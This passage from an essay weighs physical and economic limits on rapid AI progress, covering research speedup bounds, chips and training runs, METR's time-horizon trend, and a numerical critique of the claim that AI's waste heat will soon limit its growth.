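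Not seeing an obstacle for a year is different from having no limit. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it helps to illustrate the problem. Suppose that AI speeds up part of the work 12-fold, leaves the rest unchanged and doubles the overall pace. The unchanged part must then have taken about 45% of the original time. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the overall pace could rise only to

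1 / 0.45 = 2.2 times the original.

AI may also learn to speed up the remaining work, but some of that work is waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If each new generation of models needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers think. Shorter runs would allow more generations, but each run would use less computing power unless the developer had more chips.

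A hard takeoff within days, which Cannell disputes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, would leave no time to make new chips, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from better software. No known law of physics forbids this, but a forecaster who expects it needs to explain how much better the software can get and how long the necessary experiments would take.

METR's curve can keep rising for some time, but anyone who extrapolates it should also explain where the resources would come from. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they will reach about 270 hours, or seven working weeks, by November 2027. If each further tenfold gain took ten times as much computing, the 300-fold headroom in CMOS efficiency would cover only two and a half years of growth, even if chips could improve that fast. The rest would have to come from more power or better software.

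### Will waste heat stop AI?

Another argument concerns the heat that computers release into the environment. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's finite capacity for heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. Their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), adds a countdown of 6.5 years:

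1. The Earth absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it gives off, so it gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year.
2. Another 1.42 × 10^23 joules would warm it by 0.3 °C, to the widely used threshold of 1.5 °C.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 6.5 years.

Heat from computers has almost nothing to do with the countdown. Greenhouse gases cause most of the imbalance by trapping heat from the Sun, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Yet their equation for the imbalance includes only human waste heat and AI's waste heat, minus whatever AI saves elsewhere. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 3% of the imbalance.

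The next table divides each flow of energy by the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. The first row is a deliberately high estimate of the power AI uses today, equal to a thousand sites of 100 megawatts each.

| Flow of energy | Total (TW) | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing, generous estimate | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| One year of new AI capacity at Patel's limit for 2030 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
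| All human energy use | about 20 | 0.04 |
| The Earth's energy imbalance | 690 | 1.36 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | about 120,000 | 240 |

AI's direct heat is at most about one part in 7,000 of the imbalance and less than a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. (Power stations that burn fossil fuels to run data centres also release carbon dioxide, which is a separate and more serious effect.)

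In Zhu and Zhu's fastest scenario, heat from AI helps shorten the countdown to four or five years. To shorten it to five, AI would have to release an extra 6.5 × 10^21 joules a year from the start. That is about 200 TW, ten times the power people now use for everything.

Their longer-term warning is more reasonable. If AI's power use doubled every year from 0.1 TW, its heat would match the present imbalance in about 13 years. But AI would then be using 35 times as much energy as humanity does today, so a shortage of chips or power stations would almost certainly have slowed its growth first. The source of the power also matters because, as Zhu and Zhu note, fossil and nuclear power add new heat to the Earth's surface, while solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway.
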